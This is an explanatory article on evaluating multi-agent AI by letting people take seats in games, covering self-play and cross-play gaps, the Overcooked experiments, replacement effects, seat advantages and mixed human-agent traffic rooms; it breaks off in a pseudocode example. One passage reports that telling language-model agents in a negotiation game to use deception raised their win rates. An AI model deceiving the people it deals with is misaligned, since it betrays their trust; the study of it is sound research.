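# Testing multi-agent AI by letting people take the place of agents in games

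## Why an AI player has to be tested with people in the game

Multi-agent artificial intelligence deals with programs that act alongside other decision-makers, each of whom affects what the others can achieve. Researchers mostly develop these programs in games, including board and card games, video games, and small simulations of tasks such as cooking or driving. The other players are usually programs too, very often copies of the one under development, because copies cost almost nothing and can play millions of games, while people are slow and expensive. But developers intend many of these programs for use with people, and a program that plays superbly with its copies can play badly when a person joins. Researchers test for this by letting a person take the place of a program in the game.

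### The parts of a game

A seat is one player's position in a game, such as the white side in chess or one of two cooks in a shared kitchen. The player can be a person, a learned agent (a program that learned its behaviour through training), a scripted program or a language model. The game's clock advances in steps called ticks.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes the cycle for an arena game between two teams of up to five. The game's state at each tick is everything true of it at that moment, including each fighter's position and remaining health, and the score. Every player receives an observation, which is the part of the state that player may see, and picks one of the actions the rules allow. The game then applies all the actions at once to produce the next state.

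A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action. It can involve chance ("go left seven times in ten" is a policy). The return is the total reward that a player or team collects in one game, and because chance enters, researchers compare average returns over many games. For two players who share one reward, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define the expected return in a way that amounts to

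S(π, ρ) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

Here π and ρ are the two players' policies, sₜ is the state at tick t, aₜ and bₜ are the actions the players choose there, R is the reward for that tick, and E is the average over everything random. Because the formula takes two policies, an agent in such a game has a score only with a particular partner. Most of the problems described below come from ignoring the partner's policy.

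Players' goals can relate in three ways. In a rival, or zero-sum, game, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a shared, or common-payoff, game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed game, players' goals partly align and partly conflict. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Team contests combine the first two kinds. In Hawili and colleagues' arena game, the teams are exact rivals, while the five members of each team win or lose together.

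### Copies, strangers and conventions

Self-play is training or testing in which an agent plays with or against copies of itself. In the notation above, its score in a shared game is S(π, π). Cross-play puts separately trained agents into the same game, with score S(π, π′). These agents usually come from the same training method and differ only in the random numbers that started each run.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a very simple game to show why an agent can score much higher with a copy of itself than with a stranger. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. An agent that trains with its copy soon settles on one lever, say the fourth, and from then on scores 1 every time. If a second training run settles on the seventh, that agent also scores 1 with its copy, but the two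 agents score 0 together. Averaged over many such runs, agents from different runs match one time in ten. "Pull the fourth lever" is a convention, an arbitrary habit that works only if the partner shares it.

Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that it pays 0.9 instead of 1. Two strangers who reason from the rules alone cannot tell the other nine levers apart, so choosing among those earns them about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one both can single out, so they do best by choosing it and earning 0.9. Training for the highest self-play score would never produce that choice, because partners trained together can agree on a lever that pays 1.

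The general problem is called zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. In the strict version, the partner's designer has also prepared it to play with strangers. A person who joins the game hasn't prepared this way and brings habits from elsewhere.

An AI player that scores almost perfectly with copies of itself can do much worse with other partners. This happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. Other-play, a training method proposed by Hu and colleagues, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game so that agents cannot build habits that depend on the labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents score 23.98 points out of 25 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other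 runs of the same method, and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human play.

### A rival game and a shared game

Whether a good result among agents carries over to people depends heavily on the kind of goal. In matching pennies, the textbook rival game, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The AI player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ, and the person's payoff is the opposite.

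| AI player's payoff | Person: heads | Person: tails |
|---|---|---|
| AI: heads | +1 | −1 |
| AI: tails | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the AI player picks heads or tails with equal probability, and the person shows heads with probability q. When the AI player shows heads, its average payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. When it shows tails, its average payoff is 1 − 2q. Each case comes up half the time, so the average is zero, whatever q is. A person who always shows heads therefore does as well on average as one who looks for patterns.

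Equal-chance play by both players is the equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player gains by changing policy alone. In any two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium policy averages at least the value of the game (the result of best play on both sides) against every possible opponent. If some opponent could hold it below that value, the opponent in the equilibrium would gain by switching to the same tactic, so the original policies would not be an equilibrium. A person in the opposing seat therefore cannot push the policy's average below that value, however strangely they play. But an equilibrium policy can miss chances to win more. Against someone who always shows heads, an attentive player could win every round, while the equilibrium player still averages zero.

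Two cooks share a kitchen with two pots. Each picks a pot without seeing the other's choice, and the soup succeeds only if they pick the same one. Both receive the number shown.

| Payoff to both | Person: left pot | Person: right pot |
|---|---|---|
| AI: left pot | 1 | 0 |
| AI: right pot | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always goes left scores 1 with a copy of itself, but 0.3 with a person who goes right 70% of the time. An agent that always goes right also scores 1 with its copy, but 0.7 with that person. An agent that chooses at random scores 0.5 with either partner. Self-play therefore ranks the first two agents equal and the random one last, but with the person, the random agent beats the one that always goes left. More self-play would not have shown this, because left and right in this kitchen differ only in how often the person chooses each.

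Both cooks going left is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. But the equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum payoff, because a cook who goes left gets the full payoff only if the partner also goes left, and the rules don't require this.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, draw the same contrast with a pair of two-move games. In the competitive game, the AI player takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, it takes the branch worth 8 if both play well, but the person errs and both get 1. They suggest that agents that had never played with a person in training could still beat experts at Go and StarCraft because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. Teams of people and AI players had also done well in the video game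 Dota, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this may be due to the AI players' individual skill, with little contribution from coordination.

### Where the guarantee stops

Some non-cooperative agents also need to be tested with people, because the guarantee is too narrow to cover them all.

This guarantee covers exact equilibria, but training on a large game produces only an approximation. The usual measure of the shortfall is exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain against a policy by playing the best possible reply. If that amount is ε, the guaranteed payoff drops from the value of the game to that value minus ε, and in a large game nobody can normally compute ε. Good results against copies and earlier versions of the policy do not put an upper limit on ε, since those opponents may never try the damaging reply. In the arena game of Hawili and colleagues, the top-rated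 learned team won 579 of 600 games against scripted opponents, then lost all three of its games to one expert, though that expert was the game's lead developer and had no time limit on moves.

The guaranteed minimum score also applies only to games with two players. In a game where three players each show heads or tails, say a player whose choice differs from the other two gives each of them one point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them always show heads, the random player differs from them in half the rounds, loses two points each time, and averages −1 per round. A shared habit is enough to cause this, even if the two aren't conspiring, and shared habits are likely in a game with several people.

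In mixed games, a person's unexpected move can hurt both sides, so there is no guaranteed minimum result there either. Any team contest also has the two-pots problem within each team. Hawili and colleagues replaced one of the five agents in their top team with an agent of the same class trained by another method. In 24 of 25 such swaps, the team did worse by 0.8 to 7.2 points a game, and the four remaining agents kept almost exactly the same positions as before.

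### The Overcooked experiment

The foundational evidence about people as teammates comes from Carroll and colleagues, who built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked designed to make coordination difficult. Two cooks move around a grid kitchen. At each tick, a cook can step in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. To earn 20 points for the team, the cooks must put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 ticks, put it on a dish, and carry it to the serving area. A test game lasts 400 ticks.

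Each of the five kitchens was difficult in a different way. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to move around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

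Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained in self-play, in a small population of other agents, and with a human proxy, which is a model that takes a person's place in the game and imitates how people play. To make the proxy, they recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to predict a person's next action. They split the recordings in two and made a separate proxy from each half. They trained the human-aware agent with one proxy and used the other in place of a person during testing, so that the agent would not be tested with its training partner.

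In simulation, the self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the test proxy they struggled to match even a simple imitation of human play. Part of that drop in score was unavoidable, because a slow or clumsy partner limits what any team can earn. To measure this part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test proxy. This agent scored less than the self-play pairs because its partner was weaker, but far more than the self-play agent did with the same proxy. The second difference came from the self-play agent's poor fit with its partner, and better training could in principle eliminate it.

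They then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person played all five kitchens with only one of the three kinds of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens combined, its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the self-play agents, p < 0.01 against the population-trained agents).

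The result with people is weaker than the one with proxies. Before the analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. When the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06). The study with people also compared agents with one another. The result that people usually remember, the steep drop in performance when an agent plays with a different partner instead of a copy of itself, comes from the simulation.

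Carroll and colleagues watched the games and offered an explanation of what had gone wrong, though they label it speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. So an agent would stand waiting for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent had learned to use either pot. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents tended to assume that traffic ran one way round the loop, so they kept colliding with people coming in the opposite direction until the person gave way.

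People did give way to the agents, and some learned to do so. In Cramped Room, they noticed the fixed route an agent took with its soup and kept clear of it. The proxy could not learn during a game. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy. If they are right, people can hide an agent's rigidity by working around it, and the score alone will not show who adjusted.

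### What later work confirmed and what it qualified

Later work supports the basic finding. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) also reports that standard self-play agents overfit to their training partners and generalise poorly to people. Researchers have continued to run Overcooked studies with people, including one by Zhang and colleagues with 73 participants. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which tested agents with 25 people, adds that people do not all follow the same conventions, so there is no single kind of human partner to prepare an agent for.

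The main qualification concerns why agents fail with strangers. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked whether the agents' conventions clashed or strangers simply led them into situations they had never seen. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and paired them all. Then they trained ten more, changing only the starting positions, which they took from matches between different agents. Every agent still practised only with a copy of itself, so no two agents could develop shared habits.

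| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with copy | Ordinary training: with stranger | Varied starts: with copy | Varied starts: with stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in the original kitchens comes from unfamiliar situations, and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination itself. Carroll and colleagues had considered a version of this explanation in 2019 and thought it unlikely, though they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. The later evidence favours this explanation,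 at least for agents playing with each other, but no people took part in these trials. The 71 points still missing in Coordination Ring could also come from real clashes of habit.

In the row for Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen where agents had the one-pot habit, agents trained separately work together without losing a point. Gessler and colleagues attribute this to there being few good strategies to choose from. But the result would be the same if every training run picked up the same habit. Agents that all use the top pot fit each other perfectly, so cross-play between them cannot expose it. The habit became visible only when the agents played with people, who used both pots.

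Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens that pose a problem besides unfamiliarity. In some of these, only one cook can see which recipe the customers want and has to signal it to the other. Self-play agents invent signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter. In one of the new kitchens, where wrong deliveries lose points, they averaged 145 points with copies of themselves and −81 with strangers. Practice in many different places does not remove the problem either. Zhang and colleagues trained self-play agents on a simple foraging task with changing goal locations, and the agents coped with new locations but still did worse with new partners.

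In 2025, the gap between how well agents play with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar agents looked like an open research problem, but the newest results have nearly closed it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write policies as program code, test them only against copies, and aim for good play with strangers. In the kitchen where self-play agents had fallen from 145 to −81, policies written by the model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies and 172 with policies from independent runs.

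That does not show how well such policies would play with people, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading it that way, because all their partners were programs. In their Hanabi tests, one established kind of agent scored 24.12 with its copies and 23.76 with separately trained agents of its kind, but only 5.19 with a program that follows conventions human players use. Playing well with separately trained agents of the same kind is necessary for playing well with people, but far from sufficient.

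So the person has to be in the game, which means that the game the agents play must accept a person in any seat, as opponent or teammate, with its rules and scoring unchanged. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the online demonstration built by Carroll and colleagues already let any combination of people and agents play Overcooked-AI, but worked only for that game. Hawili and colleagues compared sixteen earlier games and test suites and found none in which a researcher could fill each place on a team with any mix of people and programs without writing extra code. The choice of place matters because the same agent can do well on one side of a kitchen and badly on the other. When Carroll and colleagues swapped the starting positions, scores changed most in the lopsided kitchens.

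## Choosing which seats people take

Researchers have to decide how many seats in a game people take, which ones, and who fills the rest. Most experiments use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sits where | Question |
|---|---|---|
| People against agents | People play one side and agents the other | How strong are the agents against human opponents? |
| A person among agent teammates | One person takes a seat on a team of agents | How well does such a mixed team do? |
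| One occupant replaced | Everything stays the same, including the opening position, except who sits in one seat | How much does the team gain or lose by the change? |
| Varied share of people | The group keeps its size, but agents take more or fewer of the seats | How does the whole group behave as its make-up changes? |

A contest between people and agents, or a few games with one person on an agent team, shows only how that line-up performs. If a person and four agents win 60% of their games, the figure doesn't show whether the person helped, because five agents might have won 80% or 40%. Testers can measure the difference by replacing one player and comparing the results, and they can extend the comparison to many seats by varying the share of people.

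Even in a plain contest, one person can control a whole side or several people can share it. In the work by Hawili and colleagues, the expert who beat the top agent team controlled all five fighters and could plan their moves together, while each opposing agent decided separately.

### The replacement effect

The replacement effect is the team's mean return with occupant A in a seat minus its mean return with occupant B there, all else fixed:

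Δᵢ(A, B) = E[G | A in seat i] − E[G | B in seat i]

G is the team's return, i is the seat, and E is the average over opening positions and chance. "All else" covers the rules, the other players and the set of opening positions.

Suppose a person and a trained agent take turns cooking with the same partner, in a kitchen where each soup earns 20 points. The person and the agent each play one game from each of four starting positions.

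| Opening position | Return with the person | Return with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 140 | −20 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| Mean | 120 | 140 | −20 |

Replacing the agent with the person lowers the score by 20 points per game, or one soup. Both cooks replay the same openings because scores differ much more between openings than between cooks. Both find position 3 easy and position 2 hard, and subtracting within each row removes that variation. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 8 points when computed from the four differences. If the eight games had started from unrelated positions with the same spread of scores, it would have been about 38 points, far too large to detect the loss of one soup.

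However, only the opening is the same. The games diverge as soon as the two cooks act differently, and the partner may then respond differently. The replacement effect includes those responses, so a player's individual skill can be a poor predictor of it.

In an experiment reported in *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) randomly assigned AI players to teams of people playing a party game on the Nintendo Switch. Players had a minute to collect the ingredients of a recipe. According to a magazine article on the study, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, and after the sixth an AI player replaced one member of some teams. Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of people outperformed the AI.

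Teams nevertheless did worse once the AI joined. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* adds that the remaining people became less productive and bumped into other players more. The decline was significant in teams of low to medium skill, but highly skilled teams did not suffer, so the AI's effect depended on who sat in the other seats. A swap halfway through also breaks up a pair that has practised together for six rounds. To separate the effect of the AI from that of any new partner, a researcher would compare these teams with others that received a new human member at the same point.

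The idea of judging a player by what happens to a team when it fills a gap is older than the current generation of agents. In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed a procedure for comparing two candidates:

1. Draw a task at random, such as a soccer match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team that can do the task competently.
3. Remove one member at random.
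4. Put the first candidate in the gap and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.
5. Repeat, add up the scores, and prefer the candidate with the higher total.

Dividing the difference between the totals by the number of repetitions gives a replacement effect averaged over tasks, teams and seats. That average suits Stone and colleagues, who wanted to find agents that fit in anywhere. It is less useful for deciding which seat to give a person, because it can hide a large loss in one seat when losses in the others are small.

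### One stranger in a team of five

Hawili and colleagues replaced agents in their top team one seat at a time. That team, whose agents were trained by a method called recurrent IPPO, had won their first tournament. It has one fighter of each of five classes: Mage, Warrior, Hunter, Rogue and Priest. Five of the replacements came from five other training methods, and a sixth picked legal moves at random. Trying all six in each of the five seats gave 30 altered teams, or 31 teams including the original.

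Each of the 31 teams played 200 games against each of the nine tournament entrants. Game number n had the same opponent, map, starting end and random seed for every team. All 55,800 games took 39 minutes, while a single game with a person playing took about an hour, so it makes sense to try out replacements using programs before recruiting anyone.

A team wins when it has at least 20 points and more than its opponent. Nearly all the learned strangers made the team do worse, by as much as 7.2 points a game, and four of them made the tournament winner lose more often than it won. Strangers hurt the team most in the Mage and Priest seats, whether they were learned agents or random players. Those seats probably matter so much because of the abilities the rules give them. The Mage has the strongest basic attack and raises the damage of nearby allies by 15%, but it has the least health and depends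 on the others for protection. The Priest is the team's only healer.

Within each class, strangers that stood farther from their teammates lost their team more points, with an average rank correlation of −0.84 (−1 would mean that the order by distance exactly matched the order by points lost). Hawili and colleagues conclude that position explains the loss, since heals and the bonuses that some classes give their allies have a short range. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary distance on its own. A fighter that keeps dying returns at its own end of the map, far from its allies, so some of the distance may result from playing badly.

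Agents that did well in their own team did not necessarily fit well into another. Agents from the method PQN-VDN, whose own team came second in the tournament, tied for the largest average drop in team performance when placed in another team. In their own team they stood closer together than any other entrant's agents, but with the winner's agents they stood 1.37 map units farther from their teammates than they did in their own team. Agents from recurrent MAPPO, which shares most of its design with the winner's method, fitted best in every class except the Priest.

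The size and even the sign of a replacement effect depend on who had the seat before. In games against the tournament winner, the team did 3.7 points worse, averaged over the five seats, when a PQN-VDN agent replaced the regular member, and 9.7 points worse when a random player did. The effect of the PQN-VDN agent is therefore −3.7 compared with the regular member but +6.0 compared with the random player. Researchers can likewise make a person seem to hurt or help the team by choosing a strong or a weak agent for comparison.

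None of these unfamiliar agents could adapt to the team, as a person might. A person might therefore fit in better, or might fit in worse because human play is less like that of any trained agent. The experiment does show which seats are most sensitive to a change of occupant, and a few expensive games with people are most likely to reveal a problem in those seats.

### Seats that favour whoever sits in them

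Some seats are better than others for any player. In the card game UNO, where players race to get rid of their cards, the player who goes first has an advantage. Romano Martinez and Roberts (2025) measured this advantage in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* before they tested any language models. In two-player games, the second seat's baseline win rate was 48.96%, so they compared models with that figure instead of 50%.

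Adjusting for seat matters more when the effects are small. In three-player games, two copies of a rule-based program won 36.38% of games from the first seat and 35.00% from the second, while a random player in the third seat won the rest. Romano Martinez and Roberts replaced the random player with a language model and told it to help the program in the second seat win. The best model raised that program's win rate to 35.96%, a gain of about one percentage point that was barely statistically significant. Compared with the first seat's 36.38%, the same result would have suggested that the model hurt the program's chances.

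A fixed correction works only if a seat helps every player equally, which is not always the case. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) compared how often language models won when moving first and when moving second. For most models, the two rates differed by about five percentage points or less. But Gemini 2 Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, while ChatGPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower. Testing those two models only in the first seat would have made Gemini 2 Flash look too strong relative to ChatGPT-4o.

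The remedy is to let every occupant play every seat equally often and to report results for each seat as well as overall. Hawili and colleagues balanced the seats in their tournament by playing games in pairs from the same random seed, with the teams swapping ends for the second game. With people, this doubles the number of games, and a person who has already seen a position from one side may play it differently from the other side.

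Swapping seats is impossible when the seats are different jobs. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review that sorts published studies by team type, places 11 studies, a fifth of its sample, in a group where members have different roles on a shared task. In one of them, an AI navigator works with a human pilot and a human photographer. An experiment that replaces the navigator with a person measures the effect of that change only in the navigator's seat, not in the pilot's.

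Players whose roles look the same may also be allowed to do different things. In another study from the same group, one person played the space-combat game Netrek with five to seven AI teammates. Both the person and the AI players could destroy enemy ships, but only the AI players had the job of conquering planets. If an agent that conquered planets replaced the person, the team's score would reflect the extra job as well as the change of player.

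### Why effects do not add up across seats

Multiplying the effect of one person by the number of people who will eventually join can give the wrong answer, as in the kitchen with two pots. Two cooks who both go left score 1. Replacing either of them with a cook who always goes right lowers the score to 0, so the replacement effect is −1 in each seat. Adding the two effects predicts a loss of 2 when both cooks are replaced, but two cooks who always go right also score 1, so the actual loss is 0.

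For two seats, the exact relation is

Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + I

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of changing each seat alone, Δ₁₂ is the effect of changing both, and I is the interaction, the part that appears only when both change. In the kitchen, I is +2. No amount of testing with one replacement at a time can reveal it.

The arena game contains a large interaction of this kind. Putting a single PQN-VDN agent on the winning team lowered that team's margin by 3.7 points on average in games against an unaltered copy of itself. Adding up the effects for all five seats predicts that a team made up entirely of PQN-VDN agents would do 18.5 points worse than the winner. That team actually loses to the winner by only 3.2 points a game, so replacing one agent lowers the margin about as much as replacing all five. Most of the loss from the single replacement came from pairing the agent with teammates that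 had different habits, and that part of the loss disappeared when PQN-VDN agents filled the other seats too.

A team that will include two people needs a test with two people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes such a test of a new training method. Ten participants each played with one agent, and another 20 played in pairs, with one agent per pair. The new method significantly beat an earlier one on at least one task in each setting. But the teams with two people had three members instead of two, so a difference between the settings could come from the extra person or from the larger team. Testing three-member teams with one person and then with two would separate these explanations.

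*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) describes the general problem, in which several agents under test join teammates they may not know, and the number of those teammates varies from game to game. Coping with one unfamiliar partner is only part of this problem.

### One person among three rivals

Replacement also works in games without teams, if researchers use the result of the player in the seat instead of a team's return. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare people with language models in a conquest game modelled on the board game Risk. Four players fight over twelve territories. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions that do not border each other, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

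Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. Players can also send troops to support one another, but no rule enforces their deals. Two players may benefit from cooperating for a while even though only one can win, so the game mixes cooperation and competition.

O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and faculty members from their university. Each person played between one and six games, for a total of 82, against three language models from a pool of six. The participants did not know which models they faced. The researchers then ran games from the same 82 starting positions with randomly assigned language models in all four seats. They call the average player in these games the "reference agents." They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, from the same starting positions.

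| Measure | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises to receive troops, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
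| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents approached per game | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

Four equally strong players would each win a quarter of the games. Replacing a reference agent with a person raised the seat's win rate by 19.5 percentage points (p = 0.0057). The difference between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not significant (p = 0.86), but 82 games are too few to show that the two are equal. A real gap of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

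The comparison is also less closely matched than the one in the arena game. The starting positions were the same, but O'Neill and colleagues do not report keeping the same three opposing models, so the opponents may have changed along with the player in the seat. With random assignment, this should add noise without favouring either side. The statistical tests also treat each game as a separate data point, although 40 people played the 82 human games. Several games by one skilled person are weaker evidence than the same number by different people.

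People made simpler deals than the models and rarely promised troops, though they received such promises more often than the models did. They also spread their approaches over more opponents than the reference agents did. The paper gives the share of human negotiations that ended in a deal as 83.5% in its discussion of results but 73.5% in its introduction and detailed table, so the exact share is uncertain. Both figures are lower than the models' figures.

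In their abstract, O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. Their data support this only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.00062). People kept 65.4% of agreements and the reference agents kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The evidence that people accept fewer first offers is also stronger when they are compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with the reference agents, where the difference narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

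All of these measures describe dealings between a person and language models, so a low closing rate might reflect what the models offered as well as what the person would accept. No game had two people in it, so the results do not show how people in this game would treat each other. A version with two people and two models would make it possible to compare how people deal with each other and with models in the same game.

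O'Neill and colleagues then tested some of the human habits in the models by changing an agent's instructions and having it play from 162 starting positions. The unaltered agents won 22.2% of these games. Telling an agent to press for better terms raised its win rate to 30.9%, as did telling it to seek more troops from opponents. Encouraging deception raised it to 32.7%, while barring an agent from negotiating lowered it to 12.3%. Changing a single instruction can link a habit to a result in a way that comparing models with people cannot, because people differ from the models in many ways at once. However, the improved agents played against other language models, and people may be harder to push or deceive.

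### More agents and fewer people

When the share of people in a group varies, researchers also have to decide whose results to count. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, separates the players under test from a background group of unfamiliar programs. In resident mode, the tested players are the majority, and the test is usually whether they keep cooperating with a few unfamiliar players present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adopt the group's habits. In both modes, the score is the average return of the tested players alone.

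Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, varied the mix of people and agents in a traffic game. In each round, 20 players choose between two identical roads, and a road with n players on it takes

20 + 80n/20 minutes

If the players split evenly, every journey takes 60 minutes. Before each round, all players receive a message that names the road with less traffic last time and warns that many drivers may now switch to it. The message did little harm in rooms with only people, where the average journey took about 62 minutes. In groups of 20 agents based on one GPT model, almost all the agents avoided the road it named, apparently because they expected the others to take it, and they spent about 96 minutes crowded on the other road.

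The researchers then ran 24 mixed rooms in September 2026: eight with 5 agents, eight with 10 and eight with 15. People filled the remaining 240 seats. The main measure, imbalance, is the average distance between a road's share of the traffic and one half. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 when everyone takes the same road.

| Agents | People | Imbalance | Minutes, people | Minutes, agents | Minutes, whole room |
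|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.26 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

Going from 5 agents to 10 barely changed the imbalance, but going from 10 to 15 nearly tripled it. The numbers of agents and people explain most of this difference. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the imbalance is zero at 10 agents, because the two groups are the same size. With 15 agents on one road, the five people are too few to balance the roads, and the imbalance is at least 15/20 − 1/2 = 0.25. The effect of replacing five more people with agents therefore depends on how many agents there already are.

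People also changed their behaviour by moving to the road the agents avoided. They took the recommended road about half the time in all-human rooms but 91% of the time in rooms with 15 agents. This made the imbalance lower than it would have been if people and agents had each followed the recommendation as often as they did in rooms with only people or only agents. In that case, it would have been about 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35 in the three kinds of room. The average for the whole room also doesn't show how much journey times differed between seats. With 15 agents, the people's journeys took little more than half as long as the agents'.

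Players in a room affect one another, so Ezaki and colleagues used the room as the unit of analysis when testing the effect of composition. They arranged the rooms in eight blocks, each with one room of each composition, and compared the 15-agent room with the 5-agent room in each block. The imbalance was higher with 15 agents in all eight blocks. If the number of agents made no difference and either room in a block was equally likely to have the higher imbalance, the probability of this result would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.004.

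This calculation assumes that the blocks are independent, but some of them drew participants from the same recruitment periods. Grouping the blocks into four pairs that each shared a period raises the probability to 1/16. Grouping all blocks linked by any shared period leaves two groups and raises it to 1/4. These are the lowest probabilities possible with four and two groups. The effect has the same direction throughout, but the statistical evidence is weaker than one might expect from 240 participants.

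Arrival order is another problem. The researchers filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so early arrivals tended to join rooms with 5 agents and later arrivals rooms with 15. Four of the 15-agent rooms failed to form at first and ran on later nights, as did replacements for two 5-agent rooms that a server fault had stopped. People who join early may differ from those who join late or wait longer, which could explain part of any difference between rooms.

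The confound probably matters little for the jump in imbalance. With 15 agents, the agents' own choices would have kept the average imbalance at 0.238 or more even if the people had spread themselves perfectly. The observed average was 0.259, so differences among the people could account for only a small part of the imbalance. The confound could have affected the change in human choices between one kind of room and another more, but people's choices also changed within rooms. In rooms with 15 agents, people took the recommended road 62% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% of the time in rounds 31 to 40. The order of arrival cannot explain this change, because the people were the same throughout each game.

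## Building a game in which a person can take any seat

Developers usually allow all of these arrangements by separating the game from its players. The game keeps the state, determines what each seat may observe and applies the players' actions. A short list, the seat table, records which player is in each seat.

### One tick, step by step

At the start of each tick, the game computes each seat's observation from the current state. It looks up who fills each seat and presents the observation in a form that player can use. A trained agent gets an array of numbers, a language model gets text, and a person gets a picture. The game should draw the picture from that seat's observation, not from the full state. In the arena game of Hawili and colleagues, each language-model player's prompt contains the public rules, what its own fighter may observe and its legal actions.

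Next, every player chooses an action. For a person, a second table translates keys into actions, so the left arrow becomes "step left". If no key press arrives before the tick ends, the program fills in a default, normally "wait". The program also checks that each choice is legal. In the arena game, an illegal move becomes "stay" and an illegal target becomes no target, whoever made the choice.

Once the game has an action for every seat, it applies them together. This takes care, because a program has to process the actions in some order. The arena game works out all the fighting from where the fighters stood at the start of the tick, and adds up damage and healing before checking who has died. A healer can therefore save a teammate from an otherwise fatal blow in the same tick, whichever action the program reads first.

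Finally, the program writes the tick to a log. In pseudocode, the whole cycle looks like this:

```
# AI-only game
seats = {"cook 1": trained_agent, "cook 2": trained_agent}

# Mixed game: replace the line above with this one
seats = {"cook 1": trained_agent, "cook 2": person}

state = game.reset(seed)
while not game.finished(state):
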